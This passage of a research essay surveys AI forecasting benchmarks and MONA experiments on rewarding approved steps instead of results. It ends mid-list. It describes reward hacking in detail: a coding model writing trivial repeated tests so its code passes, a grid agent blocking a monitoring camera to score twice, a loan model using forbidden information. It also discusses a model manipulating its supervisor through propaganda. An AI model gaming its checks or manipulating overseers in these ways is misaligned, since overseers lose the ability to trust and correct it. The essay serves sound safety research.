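Before this training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner about half the time, no better than chance. Afterwards it was right on 77% of pairs. To compare it with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and gave them 45 harder pairs from their own specialities, with five researchers judging each pair. The researchers' majority view was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%), and the system on 29 (64.4%). Using the answers of the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised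 the human score only to 27.

With only 45 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the size of the system's lead is quite uncertain. The researchers also spent an average of only nine minutes on each prediction. The 77% score comes from a much larger test, but no experts took it.

The system seems to have learned something much like Christiano's action X, which works for reasons that are very hard to discover. Training it only on which idea had won raised its accuracy to 77%. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy stayed at about 48%. They suspect this failed because the training examples came from GPT-4.1's own reasoning, which was already poor. The version that predicts well gives no reasons, and they call it a black box.

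Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial cues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to pick them, and its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won. They then used a language model to generate hundreds of other possible cues, such as heavier use of mathematics. For 255 of the 289 cues they tested, the system still scored at least 62% on pairs where the cue pointed to the wrong idea. They could not rule out cues that nobody had thought of. An overseer who can't follow a predictor's reasons has the same problem, because she can test only for the cues she suspects.

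The predictor was right on 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, whose results could not have leaked to it. An AI system generated about half of these ideas. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. A follow-up paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models trained on past comparisons did as well as frontier models or better, which suggests that the records matter more than general ability.

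An older and easier test gave a similar result. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, introduced BrainBench, which pairs the real summary of a neuroscience paper with a copy that has altered findings. Neuroscientists had to identify the real one. For the language models, the researchers measured which version was more probable as text, and the models beat the experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) repeated the test with models trained on backwards text, which also did very well. The patterns such a model uses therefore probably don't resemble a scientist's reasoning. But Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench easy, since even a small trained model gets more than 80% right.

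In the natural sciences, the evidence for Christiano's premise is much weaker. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. The models answered 14–26% correctly, and experts about 20%. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now about a year old.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on experiments whose results they thought they could not predict without running them, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. An overseer could make good use of a forecaster who is usually wrong if the forecaster's confidence showed which predictions to trust, but could do very little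 with the forecasts otherwise.

Such predictions are still difficult for newer models. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All of them could search the web and run simulations for up to eight hours. In each task, the model ranked a set of experiments by their measured result. One task was to rank the yields of thirteen versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in one additive. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The best system averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks, although Tu and colleagues chose many of these partly for their difficulty, which may have lowered the scores.

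Web access creates a serious risk that models will find the answers online, so Tu and colleagues hid the source of each experiment, screened what the models found, and added 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory work. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups beat chance on the unpublished tasks. GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium setting but did not score noticeably better. The models' rankings agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). An overseer who compares two models' forecasts may therefore find that they agree when both are wrong.

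The tests support Christiano's premise best where a developer has thousands of comparable results to train on, which is the situation he described. But they compare models with unaided experts. A chemist who can't rank thirteen additives might see why one of them works when someone points out what it does in the reaction. A model's advantage over an unaided expert is therefore probably larger than its advantage over an overseer who can question it.

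### Forecasting events in the world

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI systems how likely various future events are, and compares the AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them when the forecasts are due. Leaked answers were a concern with some earlier comparisons. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that slightly outscored superforecasters on questions that had already resolved, but some of its search results may have given away the answers.

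ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. If she really thinks the event is 80% likely, she can expect to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she claims to be certain, she can expect 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. She does best by giving her honest probability.

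The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5, then the best model on ForecastBench, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). Language models had already overtaken the general public by then. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

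The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with human ability as it was two years ago. Questions taken from prediction markets pose another problem, because forecasters see the current market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of them beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the price, which takes little foresight.

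The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids outdated comparisons by having people and AI systems compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

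AI systems therefore answer questions of this kind about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Few overseers are superforecasters, so a model may well foresee events better than the person supervising it.

Most of these questions are only about what will happen, but an overseer judging a proposal needs to know what the proposed action would cause. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried conditional questions, such as "if A happens, how likely is B?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

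Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. In Alexander's example, the Democrats may win an election because the economy is already bad, so their victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. Business records can mislead in the same way. If managers offer discounts mainly when sales are already falling, a model will correctly learn that discounts go with poor sales. An overseer who bans discounts for that reason may make sales worse.

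The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to measure how well AI systems handle cause and effect. In Freeciv, unlike in a product launch, a researcher can go back to a saved point, change one decision and see what follows.

### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters already rely on a Google DeepMind model whose predictions they can't explain. Traditional models solve equations for the movement of air and heat, but this one learned from past weather and thousands of storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract.

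The National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead, and later checks the forecasts against the storm's reconstructed path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. Across 240 official forecasts in the Atlantic, the average error in position ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well two to five days ahead.

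The model's lead over the official forecasts was larger in 2026. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, its five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. A 30% reduction would take about 49 nautical miles off an error of 162. The model's forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones.

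In October 2026, physics-based models predicted that Hurricane Isaias would strike near Louisiana or Mississippi, but it came ashore at Destin, Florida. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model came closest to the actual location and, three days ahead, was within a few hours of the actual landfall time. Two leading physics-based systems predicted landfall at least a day too late.

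"We don't know why they might get a forecast right," Lowry told Meszaros (2026) about AI models in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Forecasters still use the models, although Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that not knowing why makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

The 30% gap is only a rough measure of how much the model foresees that the forecasters can't. The forecasters can look at the model's predictions while preparing their own, and in 2026 the center added the model to some of the combined forecasts that guide them, an official told the news agency AFP (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). But they blend its predictions with those of other models, and they change the official forecast gradually because people planning an evacuation need steady guidance.

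Lowry says that the center knowingly trades some accuracy for this steadiness. During Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts swung back and forth at first, and Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right path sooner. Part of the gap in accuracy is therefore closer to a safety tradeoff, which the forecasters accept because they don't want to follow every jump of a model whose reasoning they can't examine.

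### When a track record can replace reasons

Hurricane forecasters have good reason to trust DeepMind's model without understanding it, but most overseers of an AI adviser wouldn't have good reason to trust their adviser that way, because their situation differs in several ways.

Forecasters have many similar cases to judge by, though fewer independent ones than forecasts, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors. The 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 named storms. A second season and the Pacific storms make the record more convincing. A company has far fewer cases. If an adviser picks the better of two launch plans 60% of the time, it would need about 100 launches to beat a coin flip by two standard errors, which would take 25 years at four launches a year.

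The cases also have to be similar in the right respect. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths very well, but its predictions of their strength were worse than a simple estimate from past averages. Forecasters noticed because they measure both. New kinds of event are even harder to predict. Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one.

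Quick results matter because people need to see a forecaster's mistakes while they can still act on them. A five-day weather forecast can be checked within five days. Developers update AI weather models every few months or even weeks. If they updated a business adviser as often, its five-year forecasts would come due long after a successor had replaced it, and the company would have a record for a model it no longer used. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) similarly says that AI's biggest advantage in the forecasting contests is on long data series with fast feedback.

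A hurricane's path also doesn't depend on what the model predicts. The model can't raise its score by steering the storm or tampering with the satellites that track it, and it doesn't choose which storms to forecast. All this changes when people or other AI systems use its predictions to decide what to do.

### Choosing plans by their forecasts

Suppose a predictor estimates the value of 1,000 equally good plans, and someone carries out the plan with the highest estimate. Because the plans are equally good, that plan is the one the predictor overestimated most. If the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, the chosen plan's estimate will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, where one standard deviation is the typical size of an error. The average overestimate grows with the number of plans scored.

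| Plans scored | Average error in the winner's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3.24 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 standard deviations |

If every plan is really worth $1 million and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of $200,000, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will have a predicted value of about $1.65 million. The predictor is as accurate as before, and its average error on ordinary plans would still be zero. Leaderboards have the same problem. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster says that if enough AI systems enter, one of them will eventually beat the human score by chance.

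Choosing by forecast can still be worthwhile when the plans differ in value. Let their true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the predictor's errors. The best of 1,000 estimates will be about

3.24 × √(τ² + σ²)

above the average plan. On average, a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of this apparent advantage is real. If τ and σ are both $200,000 and the average plan is worth $1 million, the winner will look as if it is worth $1.92 million and will really be worth about $1.46 million. An overseer who knows τ and σ can correct the estimate, and she should still prefer the winner to a plan picked at random.

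The correction assumes that errors are normally distributed. A few plans may have flaws that make the predictor overrate them enormously, and a large search favours those plans, just as it favours disastrous plans that look excellent to a manager. If one plan in 10,000 is flawed in this way, a record of 500 ordinary forecasts has a 5% chance of including one, so the predictor will probably look sound to an overseer who checks the record.

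This matters for the research predictors because Wen and colleagues suggest using theirs as a reward for systems that generate ideas. Its 77% accuracy was measured on ideas that people wrote without trying to score well on it. An idea generator trained on its scores would produce different ideas, probably including more that it overrates. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* proposes the same use but acknowledges that it lacks the experiments to show how well this would work. To find out, researchers would have to carry out some of the winning ideas, which is slow. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used had taken an average of 103 hours each to carry out.

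## Experiments that reward approved steps instead of results

Forecasting tests measure what a model can foresee, but Christiano's dilemma is about how a developer rewards the model. To compare rewarding approved steps with rewarding results, researchers have to train the same model both ways.

### Marking the working in mathematics

Early comparisons used mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of the working. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on school-level word problems with each kind of feedback. Rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers as rewarding steps, but more of the right answers came from faulty working, as when two mistakes cancel out. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected step-by-step feedback on harder problems. A scoring model trained on this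 feedback picked out right answers more reliably than one trained only on whether final answers were correct.

In both studies, people could check every line, so neither covers a step whose merits only the model can foresee. Researchers called feedback on steps "process supervision", but the meaning of the term later shifted. David Lindner of Google DeepMind told Daniel Filan, in episode 43 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), that some people had first used it for rewarding each step on its own merits and ignoring whatever came later. It came to mean giving each step a reward and training the model to maximise the sum.

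When a model is trained to maximize the sum of its rewards, an early step gets credit for every later reward it makes possible, including rewards the model gets by cheating. Lindner and his colleagues set out to study the older idea of rewarding approved steps instead of results, and ended up renaming it MONA. Lindner guessed that the name would keep its meaning for about two years.

### Training on one step at a time

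MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The training looks only one step ahead, and an overseer supplies the foresight. Let *s*ᵢ be the situation at step *i*, *a*ᵢ the model's action and *r* the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(*j*−*i*) *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) ],

where the sum runs over every later step *j*, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the sum and maximises

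*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Here *r*ᴵ is whatever the action achieves immediately, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The aim is close to that of Christiano's approval-directed Arthur, but Farquhar and colleagues turned it into something a developer can run.

The MONA paper calls reward hacking *multi-step* when at least two steps were necessary for the high reward. Suppose an honest first step earns 0.9 and leads to 0.6 at the next step, while a step that prepares for cheating earns 0.8 and leads to 1.0. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.5 and 1.8, and favours the preparation. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8 and favours the honest step. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the preparation as cheating, as long as she rates it slightly below the honest step. She often will, because preparing to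 cheat tends to look odd to someone who expects the model to get on with the task.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a general version. Training gives a model an incentive to control something if the model's action can affect that thing and thereby change a reward that counts towards the action. Ordinary training creates this incentive for every later situation and reward, while MONA limits it to the current ones.

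The reward for each step includes the overseer's approval, so the model still has an incentive to make a bad step look good. MONA therefore doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also doesn't stop a model from thinking ahead, or from cheating because of habits it acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are usually easier to detect, and that developers should make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Lindner gave the example of an agent doing a day's research. The overseer might stop the agent after an hour and judge whether it has a good approach, instead of judging the result at the end of the day. Developers who reward each of a chatbot's answers separately are already doing something similar.

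### A programmer that writes its own tests

One of the MONA experiments imitates a project in which the overseer depends on the model for part of the evaluation. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem in plain English, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests but isn't told to check whether they cover the whole problem. A test earns 1 point if its input suits the problem and its expected output is right, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and nothing otherwise. The solution earns a reward for each of the model's own tests that it passes, with a small penalty for long code.

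Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training added them up, with the tests counting a tenth as much as the code. Writing terrible tests could therefore lower the model's total reward by about 0.1, while making the tests easy for the code to pass could raise it by up to 1. MONA trained each step on its own reward. The model was already good at problems of this kind, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. In early versions of the experiment, the model hardly ever cheated, and both methods led to safe behaviour.

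After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs with different random seeds, ordinary training earned the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, so a developer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the model that wrote worse code.

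The transcripts contain a possible warning sign from well before this, when the training curves did not yet clearly show any cheating. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinarily trained model tested only single words and the empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

Filan asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. If trivial and thorough tests get the same reward, MONA doesn't push the model toward either, and the result depends on which kind it already tended to write. Lindner thought the scorer probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, even though it was instructed to judge only correctness. The researchers had not tried a scorer that judged correctness alone. Lindner considered their scorer a fair model of a person who can't evaluate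 tests well but finds it strange to see the same test ten times.

That seems reasonable for ten identical tests. It is less reassuring for a capable model whose preparations look normal, because the overseer's slight preference might then disappear or even reverse. Lindner answered that such preparations would still have to look at least as good as the honest step, and that MONA gives the model no incentive to search for them.

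A one-step trick also appeared in this experiment. The model could write code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, which passes thorough tests without solving the problem. The researchers had to deal with this separately from MONA, using a penalty for long code to discourage it.

### A camera and a longer horizon

Training language models over many steps takes a lot of compute, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the round when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice.

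The researchers' true score counts the second box as −1. Suppose the intended behaviour takes 8 moves and the trick takes 20. The agent then receives a reward of 0.92 for the intended behaviour and 1.80 for the trick, but the true scores are 0.92 and −0.20.

The world was simple enough for the researchers to vary the training horizon, which is the number of future moves the training took into account, from one (MONA) to the whole round of 50 (ordinary training). With a horizon of one, the agent did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more frequent as the horizon grew. To simulate the overseer's approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each move would be to an agent that did the task perfectly and as intended, then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poorer foresight. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. But even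 with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without any blocking.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did. An overseer with bad enough foresight can therefore be worse for safety than no overseer.

The safe horizon also depends on how hard it is to cheat. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the training horizon could be without the agent learning the trick. A developer won't usually know how many steps the easiest trick takes, so she would have to guess low. Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that started out always blocking the camera. The agent unlearned the trick about as quickly as a new agent had learned the task, which suggests that MONA changes the incentive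 and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

In the remaining experiment, a model assessed simulated loan applications under a rule that excluded some information. Ordinary training led the model to use that information anyway, while the model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using it.

These experiments are much better evidence about the danger of rewarding results than about what is lost by rewarding approved steps instead. The model never knew of a good action that its overseer would have rejected. In the grid experiment, approval came from a perfect solution to the task, and the programming problems were easy enough for the scorer to understand. Lindner agreed that nobody would build a real coding agent this way and said he most wanted to see more realistic tests next.

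### What approval would have done with move 37

Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA has a drawback, and they use AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. They think the move would have been difficult or impossible to produce with MONA because the move's value surprised even strong players.

Two of their theorems show how the overseer's foresight limits performance. Suppose a move's approval is the result a human expert could expect if she took over right after it. A model that always chooses the move with the highest approval will do at least as well, on average, as the expert playing alone, and it will play perfectly if she does. At each turn it could copy her usual move, so it chooses a different one only when that improves her expected result.

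If the overseer is an ordinary expert, the model can play better than she does through a series of single improvements. It may find a move that raises her chance of winning from 50% to 55%, then another on the next turn. But the benefit of some moves may depend on follow-ups that she would never find. If she took over after such a move, she might well lose, so she would give it low approval even though it is the best move.

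Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that AlphaGo's move 37 was such a good example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and commentators found it strange but partly understood it. Filan thought some of the opening moves that later programs discovered were better examples. People could not see the point of those openings from the moves alone, but often could after playing out about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts around 200. A group of experts with time to look ahead might therefore approve of much that a single expert would reject at first sight.

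He proposed that researchers measure this by training a Go program with approval from a much weaker program, about as good as a strong amateur, and seeing how far the trained program surpassed it. Go would suit this test unusually well because the final score can't be faked and any shortfall would be a real loss. Lindner liked the idea. He expected approval to miss some exceptional moves but still allow play well above the human level, just as he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of.

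Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward, but that this would become harder as models improved. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitoring to catch them all.

### Six ways to construct approval

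How much MONA gives up depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer works out how she would finish the task herself, and approves of a step if it would help her do that.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the step will be if the model carries on, without seeing what the model does next.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen.
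4. The overseer finishes the task herself, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases her approval on the result.
5. The model finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases her approval on that result.
6. The model finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates the same rewards that ordinary training would have used.

Suppose the step is the employee's proposal for an autumn launch. If the manager judges it by imagining that she runs the launch herself, she will reject any plan that requires skills she lacks. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be too restrictive for most purposes. If she instead asks how the launch is likely to go with the employee in charge, she can approve plans she couldn't carry out, as long as she sees why they should work. Farquhar and colleagues think this second approach will often be the right choice, and they used it for their main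 experiments with language models.

The overseer may take her time deciding whether to approve an action. Her approval can come from a tournament or a whole research project, as long as it doesn't depend on the action's results. The model can also explain its proposal first, though this gives it more opportunity to persuade her to approve a bad one.

The more powerful predictor is the most interesting design for Christiano's problem, because it could use foresight that approval otherwise wastes. If an action works for reasons the manager can't follow, the traders may still know that it works, and she can approve it based on the price. AI systems that forecast about as well as superforecasters might do the same job for much less money.

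But a predictor forecasts only the outcome it was asked about. Suppose a market contract pays $1 if next year's sales reach a target. It trades at 60 cents for a spring launch and 85 cents for an autumn launch. A trader notices that the autumn plan relies on hidden discounts, which will lift next year's sales but hurt the business afterwards. He can profit by buying the autumn contract, but he earns nothing for mentioning the discounts. The price is accurate, and it leads the manager to approve the worse plan. Training would then reinforce such plans, even though nobody had waited for the results.

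Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to serve your interests when they know more than you do. The manager no longer has to understand the model's plans, but she has to trust the predictor. She could have traders bet on profits over ten years, which would be harder to inflate, but they would wait a decade to be paid. She could also pay a bonus to anyone who exposes a flaw in a plan. This amounts to a form of debate, and it depends on someone being able to find the flaw.

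Filan and Lindner worked out that this failure can happen when the overseer foresees that a plan will score well but doesn't foresee that the score will come from cheating. If she doesn't foresee the high score, she gives the plan no extra approval, and if she foresees both the score and the cheating, she disapproves. Lindner thought the failure unlikely for a person who imagines each stage of a plan, but he agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggested another case, in which the model sets up a company with a sensible-looking target and the overseer can tell that the company will probably meet it, but not how.

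Basing approval on an actual or simulated result brings back more of the original danger. In the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed model reached after the step in question. Reward hacking returned, even though the training still optimized only one step ahead, because the model had learned to influence the decision-maker. An overseer who finishes the task herself could be influenced in the same way. When the model finishes the task in a perfect simulator, the incentives are much like those of ordinary training, and the remaining benefit is that the model can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

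Less extreme compromises are possible. Shah, the senior researcher on MONA, has suggested letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate effect of each action, which should prevent many silly mistakes. He also thinks occasional wrong approvals do limited harm. If an inattentive overseer approves of clicking "Menu" when the task is to book a table, she can approve of going back at the next step and then of clicking "Book". The agent is somewhat inefficient but still useful. This works because a wrong click is easy to undo, unlike a product launch.

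### A learned overseer

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to test these constructions against one another. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, began doing so in March 2026 with *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first confirmed the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA using the MONA researchers' released data, without repeating their full training runs. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

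Exact approval requires an overseer who already knows the perfect solution, so Heath replaced that overseer with one learned from examples of moves. He trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to the trick. The agent's approval for a move was the first estimate minus the second.

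| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent in the last row had barely trained, so its low score doesn't show that safety greatly reduces performance. It took 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Its average true score was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering around for all 50 moves. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into the hole can't carry out a plan that involves blocking a camera first. Heath makes both points. Most of his results also come from single runs.

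With more training, the agent might learn the task or it might learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes, and the experiment can't show which. For now, the experiment is mainly useful as a tool that other researchers can rerun with larger budgets and different overseers.

### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training of this kind has a large drawback and no clear safety benefit. His argument about the drawback resembles Christiano's. If an agent sends an email under ordinary training, the supervisor can give it a reward of zero, then reward it later if a good reply arrives. Under short-sighted training, she has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. Ngo thought that requiring supervisors to understand the advantages of each move in advance would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

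Shah answered that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to reward an action. He preferred to leave the predictions to the human, with help from AI, because developers can't yet trust an agent to choose actions according to what people consider good. Like Christiano, he hoped that methods such as amplification would make the overseer more capable than the agent. Shah did not expect short-sighted training to be much safer than ordinary training if the overseer is less capable than the agent.

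Ngo also had a mathematical argument. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the approval for action *a* in situation *s*, and let *s*′ be the situation that follows. For any approval function *M*, one can define the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max over *a*′ of *M*(*s*′, *a*′).

The formula comes from the usual definition of an action's long-term value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Putting *M* in place of the long-term value and solving for the reward gives *R*. For example, if approval of a step is 0.9 and the best approval available at the next step is 0.7, *R* without discounting is 0.2. Ordinary training on *R* therefore favours the same actions as short-sighted training on *M*. Ngo concluded that being short-sighted doesn't alone make training safe.

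Shah accepted the mathematics, but he thought that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one, which a small mistake in approval usually can't do. His example was a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to drive in circles because that earned points. A person watching would not have approved of the turns. Ngo replied that a supervisor who watches that closely could also correct an ordinary reward.

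The MONA experiments support Shah on one point. When two agents receive the same imperfect judgements of each step, the one trained on the sum of those judgements over time can learn a trick that no single step's judgement would teach. This doesn't contradict Ngo's formula, because the ordinary training in those experiments added up the step rewards without converting them into *R*. But a developer who had good approval judgements would have little reason to convert them, since the agent would then have to work out again what the overseer had already worked out.

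Ngo's most difficult objection concerns manipulation. A model might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict how the book will continue. If she predicts it in detail, she reads the propaganda in her own prediction and may be persuaded by it to approve the opening. If her predictions are too vague for that, they are probably also too vague to supervise difficult work. To approve a particular bolt for a rocket, for example, she has to foresee months in advance that the rocket will need it. Ngo thought it unlikely that she could predict well enough to supervise building a rocket, but not well enough to reproduce the propaganda.

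Lindner, replying to this argument in his conversation with Filan, granted that a manipulative model could earn the highest possible approval. But he thought training was unlikely to produce one, because training changes a model gradually and each small move towards manipulation would have to raise approval at the time. Ngo's story, by contrast, starts with a model that already plans to manipulate its supervisor. Lindner's reply is plausible when overseers judge a step by thinking it through, but it becomes weaker as they rely more on simulations and powerful predictors. Overseers also need those aids to make more use of the model's foresight.

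### Whether the method is worth its safety cost

When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for AI safety research in early 2025, Shah commented that he would have liked to see more work on MONA and on making it competitive. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, was sceptical. He argued that if a method like this makes models more useful, developers will adopt it without help from safety researchers, and if it makes them less useful, the evidence that it reduces risk is too weak to persuade developers to adopt it.

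Shah said that developers could use MONA in real products more or less immediately, since his team had found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. But he saw no point in doing so yet, because the added safety costs something and cheaper methods were working well enough. Nobody knew how much it would cost. MONA saves some computation by ignoring later rewards, but Lindner expected providing good approval to cost more than that saved.

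Roger advised developers to put their safety resources into other measures, such as using weaker models where possible and monitoring the strong ones. He would change his mind if MONA's drawbacks turned out to be tiny, or if someone produced decent evidence of invisible long-term reward hacking with catastrophic consequences. Another participant also doubted that MONA would perform well enough to be worth using.

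Shah replied that developers might suffer from long-term reward hacking without recognising it. He imagined a coding model that learns to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. Errors appear months later, and the developers attribute them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. If they tried MONA, they might notice that the resulting code caused fewer bugs, and only then realise what had been wrong. The safer method would then also do better on a measure they care about. Roger found this at least plausible, especially once such failures start to appear in products.

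Shah added that a developer who first tries MONA in an emergency will probably find that it works badly. He thought the biggest open question was how to give approval so that the resulting model performs well, and he didn't think anyone had tried to answer it yet. Heath has since begun to study this question in a small experiment on a 4 × 4 grid.

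## Experiments with overseers weaker than the model

The MONA experiments give little evidence about how much of a model's ability approval reward wastes, because their overseers could recognise the good actions. Other researchers have paired strong models with weaker overseers, usually smaller models, to measure how much of the stronger model's ability a developer can still use.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

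In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a language model with half a billion parameters to train one with four billion to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The larger model became almost as accurate as it would have been with correct labels, although the smaller model that supplied its labels was much worse at the task.

Researchers call this weak-to-strong training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI to imitate people supervising models more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

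1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels. Its accuracy is the result.
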